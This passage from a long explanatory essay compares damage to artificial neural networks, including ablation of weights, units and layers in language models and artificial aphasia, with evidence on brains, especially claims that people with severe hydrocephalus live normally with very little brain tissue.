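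The weight matters because it produces one enormous value, which bypasses every later layer unchanged. This value holds down the probability of very common words such as "the", which would otherwise crowd out the meaningful ones. Pruning rules based on a weight's size or input will normally keep a weight like this. A random lesion that deletes a tenth of the weights has a one-in-ten chance of removing it, and one that deletes half has an even chance.

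Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment more widely. In five models whose critical weights were already known, deleting those weights caused a collapse. The perplexity of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from 9.59 to 42,024, although it still answered 60.5% of easy science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. In five other models, the researchers deleted the largest weights and measured no effect. Those models may have no critical weights, or their critical weights may not be among the largest. The second explanation is plausible, since Llama-7B also tolerates the loss of weights larger than its critical one.

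Losing a few units can also severely damage a language model. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models of up to 72 billion weights in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They added noise to each model's input, ranked its units by how much their outputs changed, and then silenced them one at a time from the top of the list until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Silencing seven units in Llama-3.3-70B raised its perplexity from 5.41 to nearly four million. Gemma-7B reached the tenfold threshold after losing three units. A 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model reached it after losing 28, and its perplexity rose only to about 800.

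When a damaged network fails, it tends to fail suddenly. Qin and colleagues measured the probability that a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model would answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France. It was 0.74 with one critical unit silenced, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with three. They searched for the units whose loss would do the most harm, so their results don't show how often accidental damage would hit those units. If the network fails only when all three are lost, randomly silencing a tenth of its units would hit all three only one time in a thousand.

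### Whole layers

Many language models work almost as well after an entire layer is deleted, even though this removes far more than a single weight. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial in the model it tested, and that deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity. This is possible because of the same route around each layer that carries the enormous value through Llama-7B. Each layer adds a correction to a running total, so deleting a layer loses one correction and leaves the rest of the total. Image networks with these bypasses also tolerate the loss of a layer, but those without them do not, because the next layer receives a kind of input it was not trained on.

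*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern in eight models. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, but deleting a middle layer or swapping it with a neighbour had little effect. GPT-2 models were more robust than Pythia models, possibly because OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly silences units during training and so encourages redundancy. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) found that 21 of the 31 layers tested in LLaMA-2-7B could each be removed with a rise in perplexity of less than 0.5. Deleting one of those 31 layers at random would therefore do little harm about two times in three.

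The effects of losing layers add up, though. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) removed more and more layers from several families of models. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge held up until between 20% and 55% of the layers were missing, then dropped to the level of guessing. Further training after the cut helped only modestly. Larger and deeper models tolerated larger cuts.

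Small models tolerate much less layer removal. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), an AI agent tried to remove as many layers as it could from a small language model while keeping the model's answers almost unchanged by a strict measure. It could remove only one layer, and only after adjusting about 130,000 weights in the layer before. Removing two layers changed the answers too much, whichever two the agent chose.

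### Imitating aphasia

Comparing artificial networks to brains is more useful if damage makes them fail in similar ways. Several groups have tested for this similarity in aphasia, a loss of language ability that often follows a stroke in the left hemisphere.

The best evidence against a close match between damaged language models and people with aphasia comes from Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They took five models with about a billion weights each and zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights, chosen at random, in one matrix at a time. They scored the models' answers for the same symptoms that had been scored in 6,000 samples of speech from people with and without aphasia. The symptoms overlapped, but their frequencies differed. People failed to find a word in 22.2% of the human samples, compared with 0.3% of the model outputs,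 while repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of the human samples and 43.4% of the model outputs. In a smaller set that speech therapists had checked, 50 of 306 human samples fitted one of the classical types of aphasia, and none of the 255 model samples did.

The damage also had much less effect in a larger model with seven billion weights. Damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and Roll and colleagues had to damage several layers at once to see any. In the smaller models, lesions in about the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect.

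Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They added random noise to the weights of 10% to 100% of the units in one layer of a model that can name pictures. Varying the layer, the share of units and the amount of noise gave 4,000 kinds of damage. They compared the model's answers with those of 278 stroke patients on a standard test of 175 pictures, sorting the answers into seven categories, such as correct answers, related words and invented words. For 79.5% of the patients, at least one kind of damage reproduced the counts in all seven categories, to within the variation expected when one person takes the test twice.

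These findings conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues searched thousands of lesions for one that matched each patient, and checked that the matches were closer than chance. Roll and colleagues examined the typical effects of damage, without searching for a match. So there is often a lesion that produces naming errors like a given patient's, but an arbitrary lesion usually causes a different kind of failure. A model also has fewer ways to go wrong when naming a picture in one word than when writing a passage.

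*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) supports this reading. Human experts in the study classed the output of earlier lesioning methods as scrambled machine text, full of loops and stray symbols. The researchers trained a classifier to tell such text from real aphasia, then used it to choose which attention heads (groups of attention weights) to switch off. This search produced the intended kind of aphasia in 38 of 42 settings, while methods that compared outputs with patients' transcripts did so in 2 to 10. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) found that damage to chosen components looked more like aphasia than random damage of equal size. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) imitated two types of aphasia by damaging selected modules in a model made of many specialised modules. A stroke can cause aphasia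 without such a search, since it damages the tissue that the blocked vessel supplied, and neighbouring brain tissue tends to do related work.

### How a damaged network can compensate

A network can make up for part of a loss without changing any weights. When researchers switch off one component of a language model, later components sometimes change their output in a way that restores part of the missing signal, an effect they call self-repair. One cause is that most language models rescale the running total of their components' outputs to a standard length before each layer uses it, so removing one contribution makes the others count for more.

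Suppose two attention heads each add 2 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the signal has length 3 at right angles to it. The total has length √(4² + 3²) = 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives the right answer a score of 4/5 = 0.80. Switching off one head reduces the total length to √(2² + 3²) = 3.61, and the score falls to 2/3.61 = 0.55. If the network had still divided by 5, the score would have fallen to 2/5 = 0.40. Rescaling therefore recovers 0.15 of the 0.40 loss immediately, without any learning.

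A slower kind of compensation strengthens the surviving connections. Ruppin and Reggia modelled it in 1995 as an account of Alzheimer's disease, in a network that stores patterns and recalls them from noisy cues. They deleted weights at random and multiplied the survivors by a common factor. Rowan (2011), in *Effects of Compensation, Connectivity and Tau in a Computational Model*, reran this network with a later rule, in which each unit sets its factor from its own input. If a share w of a unit's incoming weights survives, and the unit multiplies them by c, its average squared input is

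c²w²S² + c²wR²

where S is the strength of the stored signal and R that of the background noise. The rule sets c = 1/√w. With half the weights gone, the survivors grow by a factor of 1.41, which returns the noise to its old level and the signal to 71% of its old level. Without compensation the signal would be at 50% and the noise at 71%. The ratio of signal to noise is the same either way, so strengthening the survivors brings the unit's input back towards the level it needs to respond, but does not recover the lost information.

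In Rowan's experiments, compensation kept memory working through considerably more deletion. But when the units set their factors by recalling only the oldest memories, which had survived best, performance became much worse at fairly low levels of damage. Presumably the old memories made the network seem less damaged than it was.

Rowan also points out that the original model had to lose about half its units before its memory was seriously impaired. In severe Alzheimer's disease, the brain regions around the hippocampus, which is essential for new memories, have shrunk by 10% to 30%. So the model tolerates more loss than the brain does, and something other than the number of lost cells must contribute to the disease.

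Retraining can repair more of the damage. *Superweight Surgery*, a small independent experiment, deleted one critical weight from OLMo-1B, and perplexity rose from 17.4 to 2,884. It then retrained one row of one matrix for 400 steps on a laptop, with the rest of the model frozen. Perplexity fell to 25.2, undoing about 93% of the increase in loss. The repair spread the deleted weight's role over many entries in the row instead of restoring that weight, and keeping only the 16 largest entries made the model much worse again.

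This case was unusually favourable because the lesion was a single weight in a known place, and the model was trained to copy the outputs of its undamaged version. A stroke patient has no intact copy of the old brain to learn from, though therapists, relatives and the patient's own memory of how things should go may provide a similar guide.

Raghavan and colleagues adjusted the surviving weights while the damage was under way. Their method moves certain weights of a trained network to zero step by step, and at each step it changes the other weights to disturb the output as little as possible. VGG-11 stayed above 87% accuracy while it lost dozens of filters (small pattern detectors) and a thousand other units. In another test, the method needed at most 10 passes through the training images, compared with 70 for ordinary cycles of deletion and retraining. But the method requires knowing in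 advance which parts will be lost.

### Early and late damage

All these networks had finished learning before anyone damaged them. Children who suffer brain damage often have not, and clinicians have long disagreed about whether they cope better or worse as a result. Some think a young brain adapts more easily. The psychologist Donald Hebb argued that early damage can be worse for some abilities, because it may take more tissue to establish a function than to maintain it. Large artificial networks seem to fit Hebb's idea, since they often learn things that a small network could store but could not have learned itself.

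Varier, Kaiser and Forsyth (2011), in *Establishing, versus maintaining, brain function*, tested Hebb's idea directly in a model of how the brain controls an arm. A sheet of 400 units (20 by 20) represents the motor cortex and drives six muscles that move a simulated arm. The lengths and tensions of the muscles feed into a second sheet of 400 units, which represents the cortex's sense of body position and connects back to the first. Connections between units that are active together grow stronger, and others weaken. Each active unit also inhibits units a short distance away. After several hundred cycles, the units that drive a given muscle form clusters, much as they do in a real motor cortex. The intact network settled after about 800 cycles, which the researchers treated as maturity.

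The researchers damaged the motor sheet at 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way to maturity. Each lesion destroyed 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% or 16% of the units (4 to 64 units) and permanently cut all their connections. The destroyed units either formed a compact rectangular patch or were scattered at random. The researchers ran each combination five times with different starting weights, each time also running an undamaged twin with the same starting weights. Learning continued after the lesion until cycle 1,000. They then measured how far muscle activity in the damaged network differed from its twin's over the last 100 cycles.

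Larger lesions did more harm, and lesions of a given size did more harm the earlier they came. Scattered lesions were generally worse than compact ones of the same size, especially early on. By 80% of maturity, scattered and compact lesions had nearly the same effect, and the network was fairly robust to both. Moving the compact patch to other parts of the sheet did not change these results.

After an early lesion, muscle activity could look normal for a few hundred cycles and then become unstable, which never happened in the intact network. Varier and colleagues compare this delay to the way some children's difficulties after a head injury become clearer as they grow older.

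Their explanation begins with the neighbours of the dead units, which survive but lose some of their input. Scattered lesions leave many more of these neighbours than compact ones do. In a sheet where each unit has six immediate neighbours, losing 16% of the units at random leaves about 65% of the survivors with at least one dead neighbour (1 − 0.84⁶ = 0.65). A compact patch of 64 dead units borders only about 35 of the 336 survivors, or one in ten. Early in learning, a unit needs its neighbours' activity before it can become strongly active itself, so losing even one neighbour can stop it from taking on a role. In the mature network, each unit depends much less on its neighbours, and strongly linked units often share targets, so one can compensate for the loss of another.

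Varier and colleagues state most of the model's limits that matter for the medical comparison. The pattern of connections between its layers is fixed, so it cannot represent a newborn's ability to send long fibres to new places, which probably explains much of the good recovery after damage in infancy. They present it as a model of injury in somewhat later childhood. Every lesion is sudden, and the largest removes only a sixth of one sheet, far less than a hemisphere. The measure is also strict, because it counts a damaged network as impaired if it organised itself differently from its twin, even if it moves the arm equally well.

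Another model gives the opposite result about the shape of a lesion. In *Three cooperative mechanisms required for recovery after brain damage*, Berger, Varriale and colleagues (2019) removed up to half the units from a mature network and studied its spontaneous activity, the bursts of firing that spread through it without any task. After scattered damage, the network behaved like a smaller version of itself. A compact lesion of the same size made the surviving units fire more often and produced too many large bursts. The two groups measured different things, however, and Berger and colleagues damaged only a mature network. Varier and colleagues had found little difference between the shapes in mature networks. In language models, too, deleting weights in blocks did far more harm than deleting scattered ones, but the scattered weights had been chosen because they were unimportant. It would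 therefore be unwise to assume that either shape is worse in general.

Berger and colleagues also tested three processes that follow a stroke in the tissue around it: changes in the strength of existing connections, greater excitability, and the growth of new long-range connections. New connections helped most, and worked best when the number added was about 5% of the number the lesion had destroyed. No single process restored normal activity, but the three together came close. After scattered damage, the same combination pushed the network further from normal, so a response that suits one kind of injury may be wrong for another.

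### Sudden and gradual damage

Neurologists have long known that a slowly growing tumour often causes fewer symptoms than a stroke of similar size. Saeedghalati and Abbassian (2012), in *The effect of temporal pattern of injury on disability in learning networks*, looked for the same effect in two simple networks. The first had an input layer, a middle layer and an output layer, and had learned to produce a particular output pattern for a given input pattern. It kept adjusting its weights whenever its output was wrong. The researchers removed 80 units from the middle layer, either all at once or one every 10 time steps, and counted how many outputs were wrong.

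Gradual removal produced a lower peak of errors than sudden removal. The first 20 or so losses had little effect, then performance deteriorated abruptly, and later losses made little further difference. After the last unit was removed, the network recovered steadily, as it did after sudden removal.

In that version the speed of learning never changed, so both networks recovered. Saeedghalati and Abbassian then assumed that severe damage also harms the ability to learn, and cut learning almost to zero whenever more than 25 outputs were wrong. With this change, suddenly losing 30 units pushed errors above the threshold, and the network never recovered. When they removed the same 30 units one at a time, with 30 steps between losses, errors stayed below the threshold and the network recovered. The permanent difference follows from the assumed threshold, so the result illustrates how gradual damage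 could be safer, but it doesn't show that brains have such a threshold.

Their second model had no task to perform. Its 100 units grew or lost connections to keep their firing close to a target rate. Again, removing ten units slowly caused a smaller peak disturbance than removing them all at once, but the network recovered at about the same time in every version.

Gradual damage helps only if the network can adjust between losses. Lusch and colleagues also compared sudden damage with gradual damage, added 1% at a time, in a network that could not relearn. Its average accuracy at each level of damage was about the same either way. Gradual pruning of language models, which helped at high sparsity, also included retraining between the cuts.

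### Does a pruned network withstand damage worse?

A pruned network should have less redundancy to protect it from damage. In the earlier example of two inputs that always carry the same value, deleting the weight of 0.3 and raising the other from 0.5 to 0.8 doesn't change the output. Destroying the larger weight before pruning would have left 0.3 of the total weight of 0.8, but destroying it after pruning would leave nothing.

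Direct evidence is scarce, but Lusch and colleagues tested how random damage affects their digit-reading network before and after pruning. They pruned it by deleting the smallest 69.4% of its weights, which lowered accuracy to 91.5%. According to their fitted curves, randomly damaging 20% of the full network's weights lowers its accuracy by 13 points, from 99% to about 86%. Damaging 20% of the pruned network's remaining weights lowers its accuracy by nearly 25 points, from 91% to about 67%.

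| Share of weights lost at random | Accuracy of full digit reader | Accuracy of pruned digit reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 91% |
| 20% | 86% | 67% |
| 40% | 53% | 37% |

The researchers tested one small network on an easy task and did not retrain it after pruning, so it was already working below its best. Retraining might have restored some of its resistance to damage, or it might have made the network depend even more on the surviving weights. LLaMA-3.2-3B, which had already been pruned, also tolerated further pruning poorly, but that may be because it is small.

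Lusch and colleagues pruned the network because they thought this would make it more like a brain. They argue that a brain's connections use a lot of energy, while engineers have often built networks with far more weights than they need. If they are right, experiments on unpruned networks overstate how much random damage a brain can tolerate.

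## How much brain is missing in the hydrocephalus cases?

The most famous claims about living with very little brain concern people with hydrocephalus. The best known is that a university student with an IQ of 126 had about a twentieth of the usual amount of brain. Random damage on that scale would ruin the artificial networks in the experiments above. If the claim is true, either brains have far more spare capacity than those networks, or the networks are a poor analogy for brains.

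Nobody has counted the neurons of this student, or of any other person in the well-known cases. The claims about missing brain rest on how large the fluid-filled cavities, called ventricles, look in a scan. Ventricles swell when something blocks the fluid's circulation or the body absorbs it too slowly. The scans show where the fluid is, but not whether the tissue around it has died or has only been squeezed and stretched.

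### Lorber's patients

In *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?*, a news article in *Science*, Lewin (1980) told the student's story mostly in Lorber's words. A university doctor noticed that the young man's head was slightly larger than normal and referred him to Lorber out of interest. Lorber's scan showed that the mantle, the layer of tissue between the ventricles and the brain's surface, was about 1 millimetre thick instead of the normal 45. The student had a first-class degree in mathematics and, in Lorber's view, a normal social life. In *Long-term memory*, Forsdyke (2014) quotes Lorber as unsure whether the student's brain weighed 50 grams or 150, but certain that it was nowhere near the normal 1.5 kilograms.

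Lorber scanned about 600 people with hydrocephalus and grouped them by how much of the skull their ventricles filled. In the most severe group, about 60 people, the ventricles filled 95% of the skull. Many of these people had severe disabilities, but half had IQs above 100.

The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Ninety percent of your brain is (not) useless*, doubts nearly all of this. CT scanners of the 1970s could not resolve details smaller than about a millimetre, so "a millimetre or so" means little more than "very thin". Hawks had also never seen a hydrocephalus scan in which the mantle was equally thin throughout. Lewin's article has no measurements of other parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum.

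Hawks also finds the IQ figures odd. Half of the group reportedly scored above 100, the same proportion as in healthy people. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with the many severe disabilities. If 20 of the 60 people were severely disabled, for example, 30 of the remaining 40 would have had IQs above 100. Either severe hydrocephalus raises the intelligence of the people it doesn't disable, or the group or the figures were unusual.

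Hawks's third objection is that Lorber publicised these people because they were doing well, so they may not be typical. The objection applies more to the student than to the whole series of scans. Patrick Wall, an anatomist whom Lewin interviewed, valued Lorber's work because it was a long run of systematic scans rather than a set of anecdotes. But without the full results, nobody can tell how exceptional the student was.

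Hawks is less convincing about the referral. He doubts that a doctor would send a student for a brain scan because of a large head, and infers that the young man must have had some other problem. That is possible, but Lorber was scanning hundreds of people with hydrocephalus, and a colleague who knew this could easily have sent the student to him as an interesting case.

Gwern adds that the story is third-hand, with no date, no named IQ test and no scan that anyone can match to the student. Gwern also says that Lorber and his associates seem to have published nothing on their data after the *Science* article, but that is too strong. *The relationship between ventricular dilatation, neuropathological and neurobehavioural changes in hydrocephalic rats* (Olopade, Shokunbi and Sirén, 2012) cites a 1983 book chapter by Lorber for the student's case, as well as a 1984 article by Jackson and Lorber.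 In the 1984 article, Jackson and Lorber measured ventricles on CT scans and found that their volume did not correlate well with IQ. This is evidence that large ventricles are a poor guide to intelligence, but it doesn't show how much brain tissue the patients had.

### What a millimetre of brain would hold

A reduction from 45 millimetres to 1 is a 98% loss of thickness, but most of the lost tissue is white matter, because the cortex is only 2 or 3 millimetres thick.

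The volume of the cortex is its area times its thickness. Hawks takes an area of 880 square centimetres and a thickness of about 2 millimetres, and arrives at 191 millilitres. This is far too low. Cheong, Anderson and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution of Brain Size to IQ and Educational Underperformance*, measured the cortical grey matter of 132 healthy 18-year-olds by MRI and found an average of 523.5 millilitres. The two figures agree if 880 square centimetres is the area of one hemisphere, as it roughly is, and the cortex is nearer 3 millimetres thick:

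2 × 880 cm² × 0.3 cm = 528 ml

Now suppose that the ventricles swell until the mantle lines the skull like the skin of a balloon. A ball that holds 1,500 millilitres, about the capacity of an adult skull, has a surface of about 630 square centimetres. A lining 1 millimetre thick would hold

630 cm² × 0.1 cm = 63 ml

Even if all of it were grey matter, this would be 12% of the normal amount. If the cortex kept all its folds, and so its full area of 1,760 square centimetres, a thickness of 1 millimetre would give 176 millilitres, or about a third of the normal volume. Taken literally, Lorber's measurement means that the student had lost at least two-thirds of the volume of his cortex. Gwern's remark that 1 millimetre is not far from the normal 2 hardly changes this estimate.

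The smooth lining would have to be 8.3 millimetres thick to hold a normal 523.5 millilitres of cortex. That is less than a fifth of the usual 45 millimetres, so a scan would show a thin rim around a large hole even if every neuron in the cortex had survived. A rim 1 millimetre thick all the way round could not hold a full cortex, but Lorber may have been describing the thinnest part of the rim.

The 95% figure would leave 75 millilitres of a 1,500-millilitre skull for the brain, but the cerebellum alone averaged 154 millilitres in Cheong and colleagues' healthy group. Either these patients had lost half the cerebellum along with nearly all the rest of the brain, or the 95% figure was a loose estimate or covered only part of the skull. Lorber's guess that the student's whole brain weighed 50 to 150 grams has the same problem.

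### The office worker and the retracted scans

A French case is better documented. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007) describes a civil servant with massively enlarged ventricles and an IQ of 75. He scored 84 on the verbal tests and 70 on the others. He was 44, married with two children, and had gone to hospital because of mild weakness in his left leg. Doctors had treated him for hydrocephalus with a shunt when he was a baby.

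His brain's volume is unknown. Feuillet told New Scientist that the team had not measured it with software, but that by eye the reduction was "more than a 50 to 75 per cent". White matter made up only about a third of the brain's volume in Cheong and colleagues' healthy group, so if the estimate is right, the man had lost grey matter too. A later paper, *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes*, mentions a man, apparently the same one, who led a completely normal life although he lacked 75% of his brain. It presents the top of the estimated range as fact and omits his low IQ.

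About 95% of people have a higher IQ than the man's 75. Holding a job and raising a family with a brain like this is still impressive, but Gwern points out that a routine life can hide large deficits, much as some adults hide for years that they can't read. A new shunt relieved his leg trouble but did not change his IQ or the size of his brain (Hitti 2007).

The remaining human case comes from a retracted paper. de Oliveira, Pinto and colleagues (2012), in *Revisiting hydrocephalus as a model to study brain resilience*, showed three scans: a normal brain, a brain with huge ventricles whose owner had no symptoms, and a brain with equally large ventricles whose owner had severe mental and physical disabilities. The Human Neuroscience Editorial Office (2016), in *Retraction*, withdrew the paper with the authors' agreement after an investigation found that the images had not come from the authors'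 laboratories and that the authors had not properly attributed them. The paper's claims about the people in the scans therefore can't be relied on.

Peter Watts had already used the pictures to illustrate Lorber's story, although they have nothing to do with Lorber's student. Forsdyke reprinted them, and Neuroskeptic's observation that the grey matter in such brains looks intact was based on the same images. That observation may well be right about hydrocephalus in general, but it is no longer evidence about a person known to be healthy.

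In 2014, Forsdyke presented the French and Brazilian papers as two independent confirmations of Lorber. He could not have known that the journal would retract one of them, but he described the French patient's IQ as low normal when it was 51 points below that of Lorber's student. According to Gwern, Forsdyke relied on the same two papers in his 2015 reply to Hawks and avoided the other objections. Neither paper now supports Lorber's most surprising claim, that someone with almost no visible brain can be highly intelligent.

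### What slow pressure does to tissue

Animal experiments show more directly what happens inside a compressed brain. Olopade and colleagues injected kaolin, a fine clay that blocks the flow of cerebrospinal fluid, into 62 three-week-old rats. Four weeks later, the surviving rats had weaker grips than untreated rats, explored less, and were slower to learn the position of a platform hidden under water. Grip strength fell steadily as the ventricles grew.

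The clearest damage was to white matter. The fibres next to the ventricles stretch first as these cavities swell, and the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, became thinner in rats with larger ventricles. These rats also had fewer oligodendrocytes, the cells that wrap fibres in myelin, an insulating layer that speeds up signals. The hippocampus looked normal under the microscope, with no obvious loss of cells, yet the rats performed poorly on a task that depends on it, so a normal number of neurons does not guarantee that they work normally.

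*Nimodipine treatment does not benefit juvenile ferrets with kaolin-induced hydrocephalus* reports similar damage in ferrets. The white matter around the ventricles was compressed, and the worst cases had many damaged axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals. Where the white matter had stayed intact, its myelin looked much the same as in healthy ferrets.

Gwern and Neuroskeptic both wonder whether the pressure packs the same cells into less space. To a small extent it does. *Effect of hydrocephalus on rat brain extracellular compartment* reports that the space between cells in the outermost layer of the cortex fell from 16.5% of the tissue's volume to 9.6%. If the cells themselves stay the same size, the tissue then shrinks to

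(1 − 0.165) / (1 − 0.096) = 0.92

of its old volume, a reduction of 8%. Packing of this kind could hide a modest shrinkage, but it could not fit a whole cortex into an eighth of its usual space.

People also tolerate slow swelling better than sudden swelling. Luciano and Deshpande (2014), in *Hydrocephalus*, describe experiments in which the density of capillaries, the smallest blood vessels, fell during the first weeks of hydrocephalus. After 12 weeks it had risen two- to threefold, which suggests that new vessels had grown in response to the shortage of oxygen. It is uncertain whether the extra vessels bring more blood to the tissue, but if they do, they would help to explain this difference. The artificial networks described above have no equivalent of these vessels.

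Some of the thinning is reversible. In *Reduction of astrogliosis and microgliosis by cerebrospinal fluid shunting in experimental hydrocephalus*, the thinned cortex of rats expanded again after researchers drained the fluid. According to a passage of Lewin's article that Hawks quotes, Fred Epstein and colleagues in New York found that in cats, stretched fibres shortened and scar tissue formed once the pressure fell. Lost elements, including neurons, did not return. A mantle that thickens quickly after treatment must have contained more tissue than its thickness suggested.

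### Two rats with swollen brains

A laboratory rat known as R222 is the clearest example of cortex that is thin without much of it being missing. Ferris, Cai and colleagues (2019) found it by chance while scanning a group of two-year-old rats, an age comparable to about 70 in a human, and described it in *Life without a brain*. Its brain, including the fluid, was about twice the normal size. The cortex towards the back had thinned to a ribbon, and the hippocampus was misshapen and far from its usual place.

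Despite the paper's title, R222 was not missing much cortex. The total volume of its cortex was only 7% below the average of five rats of the same age. Ferris and colleagues think the hydrocephalus began soon after birth, before the skull bones had joined, so the skull could grow and the cortex could stretch over a larger surface. The front of the cortex, including the areas that control movement, looked intact.

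R222's behaviour was also less normal than the paper's summary suggests. The rat balanced as well as others and found the exit of a maze in a normal time, but it explored the maze in an unusual way and spent most of the time resting in one place. When the researchers gave it objects to investigate, it huddled in a corner and ignored them. Ferris and colleagues acknowledge that a caged rat with unlimited food faces no real test of survival.

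*Sleep Disturbance and Severe Hydrocephalus in a Normally Behaving Wistar Rat* (Kyyriäinen, Andrade and colleagues, 2023) describes rat 112, one of 28 rats in a study of head injuries. Its brain had 2.1 times the average volume of the others'. Its cortex was very thin, but its cortical volume was about a quarter above average, and the usual layers of cells were visible. Swelling or scar tissue may account for the extra volume. The researchers compared the rat only with other injured rats, and they could not explain how so large a brain had fitted into a normal-looking skull.

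Before the injury, rat 112 crossed a narrow beam in 6.3 seconds, faster than most of the group. The blow left it with the smallest wound, 0.6 square millimetres, compared with 1.2 to 10.9 in the others. A month later, it was the only rat that had lost its balance completely and could not cross the beam. It also had no deep sleep, but the researchers recorded its sleep only after the injury, so they cannot say when the problem began.

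One rat is weak evidence, but the pattern resembles that of the pruned digit reader in the previous section, which performed reasonably but was harmed more than the full network by further damage. A brain that works normally in ordinary conditions may have lost much of its spare capacity. In *Memory deficits in Sprague Dawley rats with spontaneous ventriculomegaly*, rats with enlarged ventricles looked healthy and moved normally but did poorly on memory tasks. These animals fit two of Gwern's predictions about people with hydrocephalus who function well, that they have lost far fewer neurons than their scans suggest and that their deficits show up mainly on harder or less familiar tasks.

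### Test scores in groups of patients

Groups of patients are a better guide to the usual effects of hydrocephalus than individual cases, which attract attention because they are unusual. Much of the research concerns children with myelomeningocele, a severe form of spina bifida that often causes hydrocephalus. The largest study in *Intelligence Quotient in Patients with Myelomeningocele* (Alimi, Iwanaga and colleagues, 2018) compares 133 such children who had hydrocephalus with 40 who did not. About 63% of those with hydrocephalus had IQs above 80, compared with 87% of those without it and about 91% of the general population.

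Most of these children with hydrocephalus scored within or near the normal range, but the share scoring below 80 was about four times as high as in the general population. That looks quite different from Lorber's report that half of his most extreme group scored above 100.

Complications seem to account for part of the gap. In another study that Alimi and colleagues review, children who had never needed a shunt had the highest average IQ, followed by children with a shunt but no complications, then children whose treatment had led to infections or similar problems. *Asymptomatic ventriculomegaly in myelomeningocele* compared matched patients at hospitals with different policies on shunts. Patients at the hospital that operated less often did as well as or better than the others on tests of thinking and dexterity. This fits the idea that large ventricles alone need not do much harm, although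 the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

Results on ventricle size conflict. Jackson and Lorber found little relation to IQ, but Olopade and colleagues cite a 2003 study of people and rats with chronic hydrocephalus in which larger ventricles went with worse performance. Hawks mentions research linking some of the children's cognitive deficits to a smaller corpus callosum, which again points to the white matter.

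Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Alterations in Cortical Thickness and White Matter Integrity*, compared the brain tissue of 15 untreated children with mild to moderate hydrocephalus with that of 20 healthy children. The children with hydrocephalus had a slightly thinner cortex in two areas, by 0.07 and 0.04 millimetres, and scans of their corpus callosum showed signs of altered fibres. Neither difference was related to IQ, but the study included only children with normal IQs, so it was unlikely to find a strong relation.

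Data on brain volume and IQ are better for extremely premature birth than for hydrocephalus. Cheong and colleagues compared the 132 healthy 18-year-olds with 148 who had been born extremely early. The early-born group had brains 5.9% smaller and IQs 11.9 points lower on average. The IQ gap was 9.1 points after adjusting for sex, social class and the mother's education, and 6.2 points after also adjusting for brain volume, so brain volume accounts for about a third of the adjusted gap. In both groups, people with larger brains tended to have higher IQs.

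A difference of 2.9 IQ points for 5.9% of brain volume is about half a point for each 1%. At that rate, a person with a brain half the normal size would have an IQ about 25 points below average, which matches the French civil servant's score. The match is weak evidence, because a brain that small is more than five standard deviations below the healthy group's average, and premature birth affects more than brain size. But it does suggest that his case is consistent with the view that brain volume matters, while an IQ of 126 with a twentieth of the normal brain volume would be hard to reconcile with it.

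### When the hemispheres are truly absent

Lorber's description of the student brings to mind hydranencephaly, in which babies are born almost without cerebral hemispheres. According to Gwern, these babies often seem normal for the first few months but turn out to be profoundly disabled. Most die within a few years, and the longest known survival is 19 years. Gwern found no report of anyone with the condition who had normal or above-average mental abilities.

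Ferris and colleagues describe these patients more hopefully, as people who with proper care can live for years and respond to their surroundings. Gwern checked the paper they cite, which describes two patients. One turned his head towards sounds, music and the prick of a needle, and needed a feeding tube. The other had no definite awareness of his surroundings and did not follow objects with his eyes. *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* attributes consciousness, emotion and basic movement and sensation to some patients, so what they experience is debatable, but they clearly could not hold a job.

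Ferris and colleagues also note that rats and other mammals without a cortex can eat, move, mate and raise young. Gwern checked the two mating studies and found that the females only had to hold still in the right posture, while the males were less fertile than normal and needed stimulation by the researchers. Still, a rat without a cortex can do far more than a person without one, so animal cases like R222 probably overstate what a human brain could do after a similar loss.

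Children with hydranencephaly lose brain tissue before birth, so their brains have the longest possible time to reorganise. If 5% of the usual tissue were enough for a mathematics degree, some of them should do far better than they do. Which 5% remains would matter, and a thin layer of cortex might be more useful than an intact brainstem. Even so, the contrast strongly suggests that people with hydrocephalus who live ordinary lives have kept a great deal of working cortex.

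### Do the cases call for a new theory?

Forsdyke's main argument is that spare capacity and reorganisation can explain recovery from some damage, but both must run out at some point, and a person with 5% of a brain is surely past that point. Long-term memory might then be stored somewhere other than in ordinary brain tissue. He calls this possibility astonishing and says he would still bet on storage inside the brain.

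He is right that there must be a limit, and hydranencephaly gives a rough idea of where it lies. But his argument needs someone who is past that limit and still functions well, and he has no such person. He treats 95% fluid as 95% of the tissue lost, though he notes that no post-mortem studies exist. Lorber also had only his patients' IQs and did not test their long-term memory directly.

Kofman and Levin make a broader and more cautious case in *Robustness of the Mind-Body Interface*. They group hydrocephalus with puzzles such as awareness during anaesthesia and terminal lucidity (an unexpected return of mental clarity shortly before death). They argue that current models do not predict these cases and that, at the very least, the cases are hard to fit into existing frameworks.

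Whether the hydrocephalus cases challenge the standard account depends on what that account is. The French civil servant's case is surprising if ability depends on the volume of tissue visible on a scan. It is much less surprising if ability depends on how many neurons survive and how well they remain connected, because nobody knows either of those things about him. A post-mortem neuron count could settle the question. If it found a tenth of the usual neurons in the cortex of someone with normal abilities, Kofman and Levin would be right that the standard account is in serious trouble.

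## How well do people live with half a cortex or a missing region?

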